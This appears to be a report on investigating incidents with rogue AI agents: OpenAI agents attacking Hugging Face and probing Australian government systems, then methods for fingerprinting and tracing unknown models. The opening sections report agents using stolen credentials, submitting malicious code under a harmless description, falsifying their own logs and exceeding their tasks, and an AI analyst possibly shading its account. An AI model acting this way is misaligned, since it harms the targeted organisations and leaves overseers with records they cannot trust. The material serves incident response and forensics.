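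The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

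Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest, though that model could have made its own errors.

METR says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI analysts. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor argues that countering rogue AI with more AI got a real-world test here and fell short, but that is too sweeping as a verdict on AI analysts. Responders can reasonably use them to find things that a person can then check, such as the exact action that posted a message. Responders should be much more careful with an AI analyst's judgement about whether an agent was deceptive, since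 a person would have to read a long stretch of the transcript to verify it.

METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests, and it could not rule out subtler cases. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Responders can check an agent's own log against records that the agent could not alter, such as those on another company's servers.

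### Criticism of the investigation's terms

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the commentary was about the limits on the investigation. Critics asked why METR and Redwood had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face when its agents had also hacked their way across OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

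The investigators accept part of this criticism. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team writes that it was aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The team still stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. It also praises OpenAI for sharing the data during a live investigation.

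The admission is a reason for some caution, because readers cannot tell which judgement calls the team would have made differently. The restrictions on access and scope are a bigger problem. Without access to the internal model, the team could not repeat the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked anyone. The team's findings describe why these agents acted as they did in one week of July, but cannot show how often the same model would do so elsewhere.

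METR had earlier proposed a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover three questions from that proposal: whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

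The extra visits made a large difference. After the first visit, which lasted about two days, the team could not draw confident conclusions, mainly because it did not know how complete its data was. It found the falsified entries only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

### The Australian case and the use of public records

The security company Asymmetric Security investigated a different case with much less access, using only public data. In 48 hours, its team examined reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. Because the reports already attributed the agents to OpenAI, the study does not test whether public records can identify a developer.

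The agents' sandbox gave them limited web access, so they used public services to open pages and run code. One of these services publishes a report on every link it opens. The agents collected their results from these reports, leaving a public record of their methods. Web archives had kept other requests from the agents.

Majid and colleagues inferred from this material that someone had probably given the agents research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation. The agents had searched for trade figures, university statistics, and health and prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. They reached the institute's pre-production system, a version of its site used for testing, and processed a spreadsheet of monthly prescription data. As far as the investigators know, all the data the agents retrieved from such systems was already public.

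Other requests looked more like an attacker's reconnaissance. The agents probed for exposed files that could reveal private information, and they sent a US Department of Education database a request that could have made it return more records than it should. The investigators found no proof that either attempt had worked.

They could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that outsiders could not see. Public data can therefore establish only a minimum account of what the agents did. The institute's own server logs would be a better source, since they could include requests that never passed through a public service.

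Asymmetric's study is closer than METR's to what most responders could manage in two days. It identified the sites the agents had approached, some of their methods and a plausible task. Without the agents' private reasoning, it had much less evidence about why they kept going when the information was hard to get, or whether they knew they were exceeding their task.

### Which records should exist

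Many of these difficulties arose because nobody had kept the records or investigators could not obtain them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy their agents retain activity logs, system documentation and information about tools.

Activity logs should contain every input and output of the model and the other parts of the system. This includes the developer's and the user's instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, and its actions. Each entry needs a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the component that produced it. METR's team had to reconstruct the times of individual actions and lost an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity on the board when working environments reset.

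System documentation should include the exact version of the model and harness, the settings in use, and a log of recent changes. Investigators who also have access to the model can then try to reproduce the incident. For each tool, developers should record what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, and the state of the tool before and after. Investigators could often tell from these records whether an attempt succeeded.

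Complete logs contain private information and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a fixed initial period and extending it when an incident needs investigation, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work. They also suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request.

These recommendations depend on the developer or deployer cooperating, which a victim facing an unknown agent cannot count on. The victim's best protection is to record its own side of the exchange in full, including its servers' replies, and to store the records where an intruder with administrator access cannot change them.

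## Recognising a known model from its answers

Responders with black-box access to an unidentified system can compare its answers with those of known models to try to work out which one it is. This is called behavioural fingerprinting. Only some of the methods also work on text that a system has left behind.

### Asking the model for its name

The quickest test is to ask the system which model it is, but the reply is weak evidence. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested 42 models, and only a few correctly gave their name or origin. Most of those gave the model family, such as Phi, but not the version. Others named another company's model, as when openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT and Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. This usually happens when developers train a model on text generated by another model.

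An operator can also use the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message, to dictate how the model identifies itself. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a blog post by the search marketing firm DEJAN, reproduces the system prompt of Ox Alpha, a model that appeared online in August 2026 without its maker's name. The prompt instructed the model to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation.

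A system running on ChatGPT is likely to say that it is ChatGPT, but so are many models trained on ChatGPT's output, though somewhat less so, which makes the likelihood ratio low. Wrong answers can still be useful, because different models make different mistakes and each tends to repeat its own. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" was the most reliable question of this kind, because changes to the system prompt affected the reply less. Responders can treat the reply as one more feature to compare, whether or not it is true.

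### LLMmap and the basic procedure

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool whose procedure later methods adapt. They modelled it on network scanners, which recognise a computer's operating system from how it handles unusual messages.

The first step is to choose the queries. A good query gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and sampling settings, which control how random its answers are. If d measures the distance between two answers, a good query q makes

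E[d(v(q), v′(q))]

large for two different models v and v′, and makes

E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))]

small for one model v in two configurations s and s′. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising queries and searched for a small set that worked well together, ending with eight. The types they considered included questions about the model itself, harmful requests (because models refuse in characteristic words), ethical questions, and sentences that mix languages. Some queries that separated models poorly on their own improved the set, because they helped with particular models.

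The next step is to collect answers from every known model under many configurations. LLMmap used 75 configurations per model. These varied the system prompt and sampling settings, and some added retrieved documents or a request to reason step by step.

The tool then uses an embedding model to convert each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network combines the eight query-answer pairs into one signature of 384 numbers. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network so that a model's signature stays similar across configurations but differs from those of other models.

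Finally, LLMmap compares the unknown system's signature u with each signature w in a reference library, using the cosine similarity

u · w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖),

and picks the closest. Responders can add a new model to the library by recording its signature, without retraining the network.

With this library, LLMmap identified the right model 91% of the time. A more specialised version, which can identify only the 42 models it was trained on, reached 95.3% accuracy with eight queries and about 90% with three. These tests used system prompts that had not appeared in training, and almost entirely different sampling settings. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of the training and then added it to the library, accuracy for that model averaged 81.2%. The 81.2% figure is the best guide for responders, because they will often be trying to identify models newer than their tools.

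Many of the errors involved closely related models. The specialised version did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with relatives such as a version fine-tuned by the company Abacus.AI. Such a mistake could lead responders to call the wrong company. LLMmap is also poor at tracing a derived model to its parent. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

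### AdaptPrint and more realistic services

LLMmap sends every service the same eight queries, and some services will block them. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran these queries through common safety filters. One filter flagged three of them as attempts to override the model's instructions, and another flagged four as jailbreak attempts. Many services also answer questions on only one subject. Across 18 kinds of service, a filter for irrelevant questions flagged 133 of 144 LLMmap queries. A blocked query may return only a stock refusal, which reveals little about the model.

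AdaptPrint, their alternative, uses a separate language model to write ordinary questions on the service's own subject. For a pet care service, one question came from a cat owner deciding whether to visit an emergency vet. The question needs enough detail for models to answer it differently, but it should lead to one main line of reasoning so that the same model answers consistently. AdaptPrint then makes three comparisons:

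- **Direct probing:** every candidate model answers the same question, and AdaptPrint compares the answers with the unknown system's.
- **Continuation probing:** AdaptPrint cuts the unknown system's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there. It compares the results with what the system actually wrote next.
- **Follow-up probing:** the unknown system and the candidates all answer a further question, with the first question and answer as context.

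The last two comparisons reduce the effect of a hidden system prompt, because a long passage of the unknown system's own text also shapes what the candidates write. A candidate that is the same model is more likely to continue in the same way.

To compare answers x and y, AdaptPrint averages two measures. One is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which reflects meaning. The other reflects wording:

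|G(x) ∩ G(y)| / |G(x) ∪ G(y)|,

where G(x) is the set of short sequences of words or other text units in x. The candidate with the highest total score across the three comparisons is the match.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models behind 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. They also ran LLMmap on the same cases.

| | LLMmap | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the unknown system | 8 | 6 |
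| Accuracy in LLMmap's own test, 42 candidates | 95.3% | Not tested |
| Accuracy in AdaptPrint's test, 27 candidates | 36.6% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy in AdaptPrint's test, 12 candidates | 57.4% | 87.0% |

AdaptPrint's six queries come from three questions, each with a follow-up. With only one question, its accuracy was between 56% and 66%, so asking several is worthwhile. It identified at least 8 of the 12 models with every system prompt tested. In a smaller test of 12 model and system prompt pairs, it remained effective across six sampling settings, from no randomness to high randomness. The queries, including those to the candidate models, cost about four cents per unknown system.

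LLMmap's fall in accuracy from 95.3% to 36.6% has several possible causes. Many of the models were newer, the system prompts were often longer and more specific, and its library contained signatures recorded under only one general system prompt. In the test with 12 candidates, the library also included signatures from other system prompts, which probably explains part of the improvement. Li and colleagues designed both AdaptPrint and the test, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a published accuracy figure when the service differs from those used to measure it.

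AdaptPrint identified Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 in fewer than 10 of 18 cases, mainly because the model often writes long answers and the wording measure penalises extra text. A measure that ignores the extra text raised this to 13 of 18, but cut accuracy across all the models to 32.4%. Responders should choose a measure before they see the results, or they may choose one that favours the model they already suspect.

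The 27 candidates are mostly smaller, cheaper models, and none comes from Anthropic or Z.ai. The tests covered services that answer questions, but an agent would spend much of its time issuing commands. AdaptPrint's accuracy on an agent running a leading model is therefore unknown. The method also assumes that one model answers throughout, while some services send different questions to different models.

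### Testing whether two services give the same answers

Responders sometimes need to compare just two services, for example to check whether a service has changed since the incident or whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether two services return answers from the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is equally likely from either service.

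The tester sends both services prompts from the same set and collects N answers from each. Let D_P be the sample from the reference service and D_Q the sample from the service under test. The test statistic is

MMD = [Σ_PP k(z, z′) + Σ_QQ k(z, z′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ_PQ k(z, z′) / N².

Here MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and z and z′ are each a prompt with its answer. The first sum runs over pairs of different items in D_P and the second over pairs of different items in D_Q, counting each pair in both orders. The third runs over pairs with one item from each sample. The function k is zero if the prompts differ. Otherwise it is the number of positions where the two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

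With a single prompt, the statistic is the average agreement within the first sample, plus the average agreement within the second, minus twice the average agreement between them. Suppose one service answers "red cat" and "red dog", and the other answers "blue cat" twice. The first service's answers agree in one position, the second's agree in two, and answers from different services agree in 0.5 positions on average. The statistic is 1 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. If the services draw their answers from the same distribution, the statistic should be close to zero.

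To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester can pool the answers, shuffle them between the two samples many times and recalculate the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues first tried this on changes they had made themselves, such as watermarking and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected a change 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It did much worse on one mild form of quantization. When they replaced one model with another, the test always detected the swap, except between some Llama models, where it did so about three-quarters of the time.

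They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A failed test does not prove that a provider has swapped the model. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers suggested that it was still Llama, with less varied output. A different system prompt or sampling setting could also cause a failure, so the test is hard to interpret when responders do not know how the service is set up.

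Passing the test is also inconclusive, because the services may differ on prompts that nobody tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives this warning after applying the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It also used LLMmap, and the two methods broadly agreed. For example, both found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. This agreement is useful because the methods examine different properties of the answers.

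Model equality testing is a poor way to choose among many candidates. When Li and colleagues tried this, it picked the right model out of 27 only 7.5% of the time, largely because it often gave many models the same score. It is better for checking a suspicion that responders already have about which model it is. Responders can also save a service's answers on the first day of an incident and use them later as the reference sample, to check whether the provider has since changed the model.

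### When the true model is missing from the list

The open-set problem is serious for any method that picks the closest candidate, because the method will always name a model, even when the true one is missing from the library. Responders therefore need a rule for rejecting the best match, and they need to know how well it works in such cases.

A minimum similarity score may seem the obvious rule, but Li and colleagues found that scores were not comparable from one unknown system to another. AdaptPrint instead uses the gap between the two best candidates. It accepts the first only if

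s₁ − s₂ ≥ τ,

where s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest scores and τ is the threshold. A higher threshold rejects more models that are missing from the library, but it also rejects more correct matches. Li and colleagues found a good balance at thresholds of 0.01 to 0.0125, on a scale where a perfect match on one question would score 1. The winner's lead can therefore be very small even when the match is right.

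The gap can mislead when models are related. If the library holds two almost identical versions of the true model, both will score highly and the rule may reject them, even though either match would have identified the right family. If the true model is missing but one close relative is present, that relative may outscore the others by a wide margin and the rule may accept it. An outsider fingerprinting the unreleased OpenAI model in the July intrusion could have made the second mistake by matching it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

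LLMmap uses a separate classifier to decide whether a system is in its library. Pasquini and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 82% on this task, but how far a match can be trusted also depends on how often the true model is missing from the library. Suppose the classifier is right 82% of the time, whether or not the model is in the library. If 50 of 100 incidents involved systems in the library, it would accept about 41 of those and 9 of the others, so at least 18% of the accepted systems would get the wrong name. If only 10 of the 100 did, it would accept about 8 of those and 16 of the others, and about two-thirds of the accepted systems would get the wrong name.

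Testers check how a method handles a model missing from its library by removing one, presenting it as the unknown system and counting how often the method accepts another model. Li and colleagues did this with all 27 candidates and again with the 12 target models, which came from 12 different developers. The larger pool is closer to what responders face, because relatives of the missing model often remain in it. Testers should also remove a whole family, since an unreleased version of a familiar model and the first model from a new developer may cause different errors.

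A responder who finds a good match can reasonably report that the system "answers most like" a certain model among those in the library. To report that the system is that model, the responder also needs a reason to think the true model was in the library.

### Unlabelled models on public platforms

Companies sometimes test new models under code names on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Outsiders try to guess who made them, and the company often reveals the answer later. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists several cases from that year. Pony Alpha, which appeared in February, was an early version of GLM-5 from Zhipu (now Z.ai). In March, Xiaomi confirmed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

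Ox Alpha was released anonymously on 20 August, and two popular guesses about its maker were wrong. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) that some people suspected Xiaomi because it had launched Hunter Alpha the same way. An error involving the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, also seemed to match a Xiaomi model. According to DEJAN, many others expected a Google Gemini model after several Google employees posted vague hints. Z.ai announced on 26 August that the model was its own, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026).

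The comparison with Hunter Alpha was weak evidence because Z.ai had also launched a model this way, with Pony Alpha. Z.ai was the most popular guess, and there was better evidence for it. One user ran 11 tokenizer tests on Ox Alpha and ten other models, counting how many tokens each model used for the same text. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM on all 11, while no other company's model matched on more than four. In a test using numbers, for example, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens and DeepSeek used 98. Ox Alpha also accepted almost the same restricted set of options as GLM-5.3, which had adopted them only two days before Ox Alpha appeared.

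These tests pointed to the right family but could not have matched Ox Alpha to its exact version. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* confirms that Z.ai launched the model as GLM-5.3-Flash only after the anonymous test, so no library could have listed it under that name. The tokenizer tests also could not rule out that another company had built Ox Alpha from one of Z.ai's open-weight models, because a derived model usually keeps its parent's tokenizer.

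Responders who probe an unlabelled service should also consider what information their prompts disclose. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt, so anyone who pasted in confidential logs would have given them to an unknown company.

### Imitated fingerprints

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that a dishonest provider can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

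A match is weaker evidence if a different model could be imitating the suspected one, especially when the operator has something to gain from a false identity. Suppose a test matches the true model 80% of the time and matches a different model by accident 4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. If 10% of the systems running a different model imitate the suspected one, and pass as often as the real model, the chance of a false match rises to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 11.6%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 7. More queries of the same kind would do little to separate the real model from a good imitation. Evidence that the operator does not control, such as a provider's own account records, would be much more useful.

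### Working from stored text

Responders with trace-only access cannot use LLMmap's standard procedure, because it requires answers to its own eight queries. Model equality testing can work on stored answers only if the records contain many answers to prompts that responders can also send to the reference model. A company that has logged repeated calls to an AI service may have such records, but an intruder is unlikely to leave them.

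Two of AdaptPrint's comparisons, direct probing and continuation probing, are more promising because they need only a question and the unknown system's answer to it. Responders could run them on a stored exchange by querying only the candidate models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the two together picked the right model 73.6% of the time using three questions. Continuation probing of a single answer was right 53.3% of the time, on a smaller set of system prompts. Both figures come from questions that AdaptPrint generated for this purpose. Accuracy fell substantially when Li and colleagues substituted a question from a coding benchmark, and identifying a model from an intruder's logs may be no easier. Responders may also not have the instructions the agent was answering.

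If the candidates are open-weight, responders can measure how predictable each one finds the stored text. For a text of T tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

−(1/T) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that a candidate gives each token after reading the ones before it. A lower value means the text is more typical of that candidate. Li and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of four small open-weight models and found that each model generally gave the lowest values to its own answers. This was a check on the idea behind AdaptPrint, and it did not include text from a model outside the four. Responders usually cannot use the method on closed models, because it requires the candidate's probabilities for text that someone else has supplied.

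Other methods compare the text itself. McGovern and others, cited by Pasquini and colleagues, found differences in vocabulary and grammar between families of models. DEJAN compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of other models by compressing their texts with gzip, a common file compression program. Two texts compress better together when they share many phrases. The result pointed to GLM, which was correct, but one success does not establish an error rate. These comparisons are quick and need no access to the unknown system, but a text's subject also affects its vocabulary. Responders should therefore compare the intruder's text with text that the candidates have written about the same task.

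## Tracing what a model was built from

Fingerprinting works best when the unknown system runs a model already on the responders' list. Often the model will not be on the list, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, compress it or blend it with another, then run the result under a new name. Provenance analysis aims to establish where such a system came from, including its lineage (the earlier model it was made from).

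Responders can look for evidence in the model's files, its answers, and other organisations' records. Examining the files requires weight access, and getting answers from the model requires at least black-box access. With trace-only access, outside records are usually the best option.

### Hashes, settings and architecture

Responders who have a model's files should start by computing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches that of a published file, the two files are almost certainly identical, and responders can trace the model within minutes. They learn much less from a mismatch, because converting a model to another file format changes the hash without changing how the model behaves.

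The next step is to read the configuration, which lists the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. An operator can edit the names in this file, but the shapes of the weight arrays are harder to disguise, since the software needs them to run the model. Derived models also tend to keep their parent's tokenizer, the clue that linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai.

These details are better at ruling out a parent than at confirming one, because developers often copy a successful design and train their own weights from scratch. TinyLlama, an open-weight model, uses the architecture and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it independently. A responder who read only its configuration could wrongly conclude that it came from Meta.

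### Comparing the weights

Independently trained models end up with very different weights, while fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. The simplest test of whether one model was built from another is therefore to compare their weights position by position. This works unless someone has rearranged the weights to hide their origin.

Rearranging them is easy. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. It relies on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, and in the basic design these affect the attention scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns). Someone can double every number in W_Q and halve every number in W_K, and the model will behave exactly as before. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, give the general form of this disguise:

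W_Q → P W_Q C and W_K → P W_K C⁻ᵀ,

where P reorders the rows, C is any invertible matrix and C⁻ᵀ is its inverse with rows and columns swapped.

HuRef, an early method, combined weight matrices in ways that cancel out such changes. SELF, a successor, computes two products from each of the model's first few layers:

X = W_Q W_Kᵀ and Y = W_Qᵀ W_K.

Under the disguise, C cancels out of X, which becomes P X Pᵀ. Reordering rows and columns does not affect a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, so these stay the same. Y becomes Cᵀ Y C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as Y (another set of numbers that characterises a matrix). SELF uses the largest of both as the fingerprint. Small changes to the weights also have a limited effect, because if training changes a matrix M by Δ, no singular value σ can move by more than the size of the change:

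|σᵢ(M + Δ) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖Δ‖.

Another approach compares what happens inside the two models as they process the same text. REEF, the best-known example, uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X and Y now hold one model's internal representation of one input, with the average subtracted from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and the models do not need to have the same width.

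This approach is weak because independent models may process the same text in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF wrongly matched many unrelated models. They also showed that a dishonest accuser could raise HuRef's similarity score between unrelated models by choosing the inputs, which is why SELF uses no inputs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also extracts fingerprints from the weights, then applies CKA to them. *AttnDiff* (2026) still uses inputs, and builds its fingerprint from the models' attention on pairs of prompts that differ by a single word.

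### What survives modification

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark that tests how well such methods work on models that people have changed. It contains 149 versions of seven open-weight foundation models, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. A method must compare each version with 13 possible source models and decide, for each one, whether the version was derived from it.

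The main score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen derived pair looks more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The results below include PDF, a method that compares how the spread of values in the attention matrices varies from layer to layer.

| Change to the model | HuRef | PDF | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.843 |
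| Fine-tuning a small set of weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Quantization | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 |
| Merging with another model | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.936 |
| Distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| All versions | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.896 |

HuRef and PDF, which use the weights directly, lose little accuracy under any of these changes. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, PDF finds 99.2% of derived pairs, HuRef 94.3% and REEF 63.4%. Each method took 50 seconds or less to process four models on two consumer graphics cards, which is fast enough for use during an incident. The two weight-based methods did worst when TinyLlama was the source model, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.877.

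LeaFBench does not cover pruning, which removes less important weights to make a model smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that SELF withstood pruning, quantization, and fine-tuning in tests on model families including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B.

Merging and distillation also make a match harder to interpret. A merged model blends the weights of two or more models, so responders should keep checking other candidates after they find the first match. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's output. A weight comparison will identify the model that supplied the starting weights, but not the one whose output was imitated. For example, DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on text from DeepSeek-R1. Their weights can be traced to Qwen, although much of how they reason comes from DeepSeek-R1.

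Similarity also doesn't show which model came first. Two models may match because one was built from the other or because both were built from a third. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes a method called MoTHer that tries to reconstruct the family tree. It judges how closely models are related by the differences between their weights. It infers which is the parent from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains, which tends to move steadily in one direction during training. Release dates can be a simpler check if the developers published both models.

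People have already used such comparisons in public disputes. Shao and colleagues cite a case in which fingerprinting showed that a Stanford student group had plagiarised a model called MiniCPM. They also cite 2025 studies suggesting that a well-known open-weight model may derive from Qwen-2.5.

### Testing lineage through answers

Responders who can only query a system have to infer its lineage from its output. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases its test on the observation that a fine-tuned model still tends to choose the same next token as its parent. Unrelated models also sometimes agree, so the test needs to measure how much agreement is normal between them.

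The tester picks T short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model would continue it with "be". The tester sends them to the suspect, the candidate parent and several control models, which should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but have no connection to the suspect. For the candidate and each control, the tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the model's first token matches the suspect's.

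The tester then runs a statistical test comparing the candidate's μ with that of each control. Each comparison gives a p-value, and a low p-value means a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Making many comparisons increases the risk that one looks significant by luck, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester declares a match only if every comparison passes.

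Suppose the tester uses 1,000 prompts and three controls, and the suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 480 of them.

| Control | Prompts on which it agrees with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 410 | 0.0008 | 0.025 |
| C | 430 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the tester reports a match. If control C had agreed on 450 prompts, its p-value would have been about 0.09 and the test would have failed. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, that p-value would fall to about 0.01 and the test would pass. More prompts therefore help detect weaker family resemblances, but they can also make a small accidental resemblance statistically significant.

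Nikolić and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the reported parents were correct (precision), and the test found 80–90% of the real derivations (recall). With 500 prompts on the collection of smaller models, precision was 95% but recall was only 56%. When they chose the prompts that best separate the known models, 500 worked about as well as 3,000.

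In these tests the method had to find the parent among all the original models in the collection. Precision was close to 100% when the testers named one suspected parent in advance, which is a good reason to narrow the list first using the configuration or other evidence.

The test depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which contained many specialised models. Coding models agree with each other more than with general models, so if the suspect is a coding model, general controls make an unrelated coding model look like its parent. The opposite error occurs if one of the controls is an unrecognised relative of the suspect, because it will agree with the suspect about as often as the true parent does, and the test will miss the parent.

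### Newer black-box tests

Later methods try to get more information from each query. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which uses about 300 prompts that each make the parent slightly prefer one word over another. The technique comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. A derived model should share most of these arbitrary preferences. Creating the prompts requires the parent's weights and takes about 60 hours on one graphics card, though a team can split the work across many cards. If the suspect's service returns only text, testers send each prompt 100 times to see which word is more common.

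ZeroPrint, from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measures how a model's answers change when its input changes slightly. It replaces some words in a coding prompt with similar ones, converts the prompts and answers into embeddings, and estimates the matrix J that best fits

change in answer ≈ J × change in prompt.

This matrix is the fingerprint. The idea is that a model's reactions to small changes contain more information about its weights than its answers do.

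SetPrint also compares reactions to altered prompts, but does not need to estimate a matrix. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, swap neighbouring letters in a few words and record how each model's answer shifts. If rᵢ is the source model's shift after alteration i, sᵢ is the suspect's, and r̄ and s̄ are their averages over all K alterations, the score is

(1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄).

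Subtracting the averages removes the part of the reaction that is the same for every typo. The score is high when the same typo affects both models in the same distinctive way. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's shifts so they no longer lined up with the source's, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, no better than guessing.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) traces a model to its source through inherited wrong answers, much as manuscript scholars trace copies through inherited variants. It looks for multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in a consistent way. The source model should strongly prefer the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model should rarely choose it. In one example, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave its parent's answer to 39 of 40 such questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model did so on 10.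 Choosing from four options leaves little room for the differences in style found in open-ended answers.

| Method | Access to the possible parent | Queries to the suspect | Tested on | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance testing | Text | 3,000, or 500 selected | Own collections | 80–90%, at 90–95% precision |
| LLMPrint | Weights | About 30,000 | Own collection | 81–98%, with at most 1.5% false matches |
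| ZeroPrint | Text | 200 | LeaFBench | 36.6%, with 1% false matches |
| Stemma | Scores for each possible next token | 160, plus a short calibration | Own collection | 87.8%, with 1% false matches |
| SetPrint | Text | 200 | LeaFBench | 40.3%, with 1% false matches |

Figures from different collections are not directly comparable, as Stemma's tests show. Zhang and colleagues ran several rival methods on their 770 pairs of models. LLMPrint found only 7.1% of the related pairs when the threshold allowed 1% false matches, and model provenance testing had an AUC of 0.556. Prompt format explains much of this. Many suspect models received prompts inside a chat template, the hidden formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply, while the original models received plain text. When every model received plain text, model provenance testing reached an AUC of 0.988, slightly above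 Stemma's 0.965. Responders querying a commercial chat service usually cannot remove the template, so 0.556 is the better guide to what they would get.

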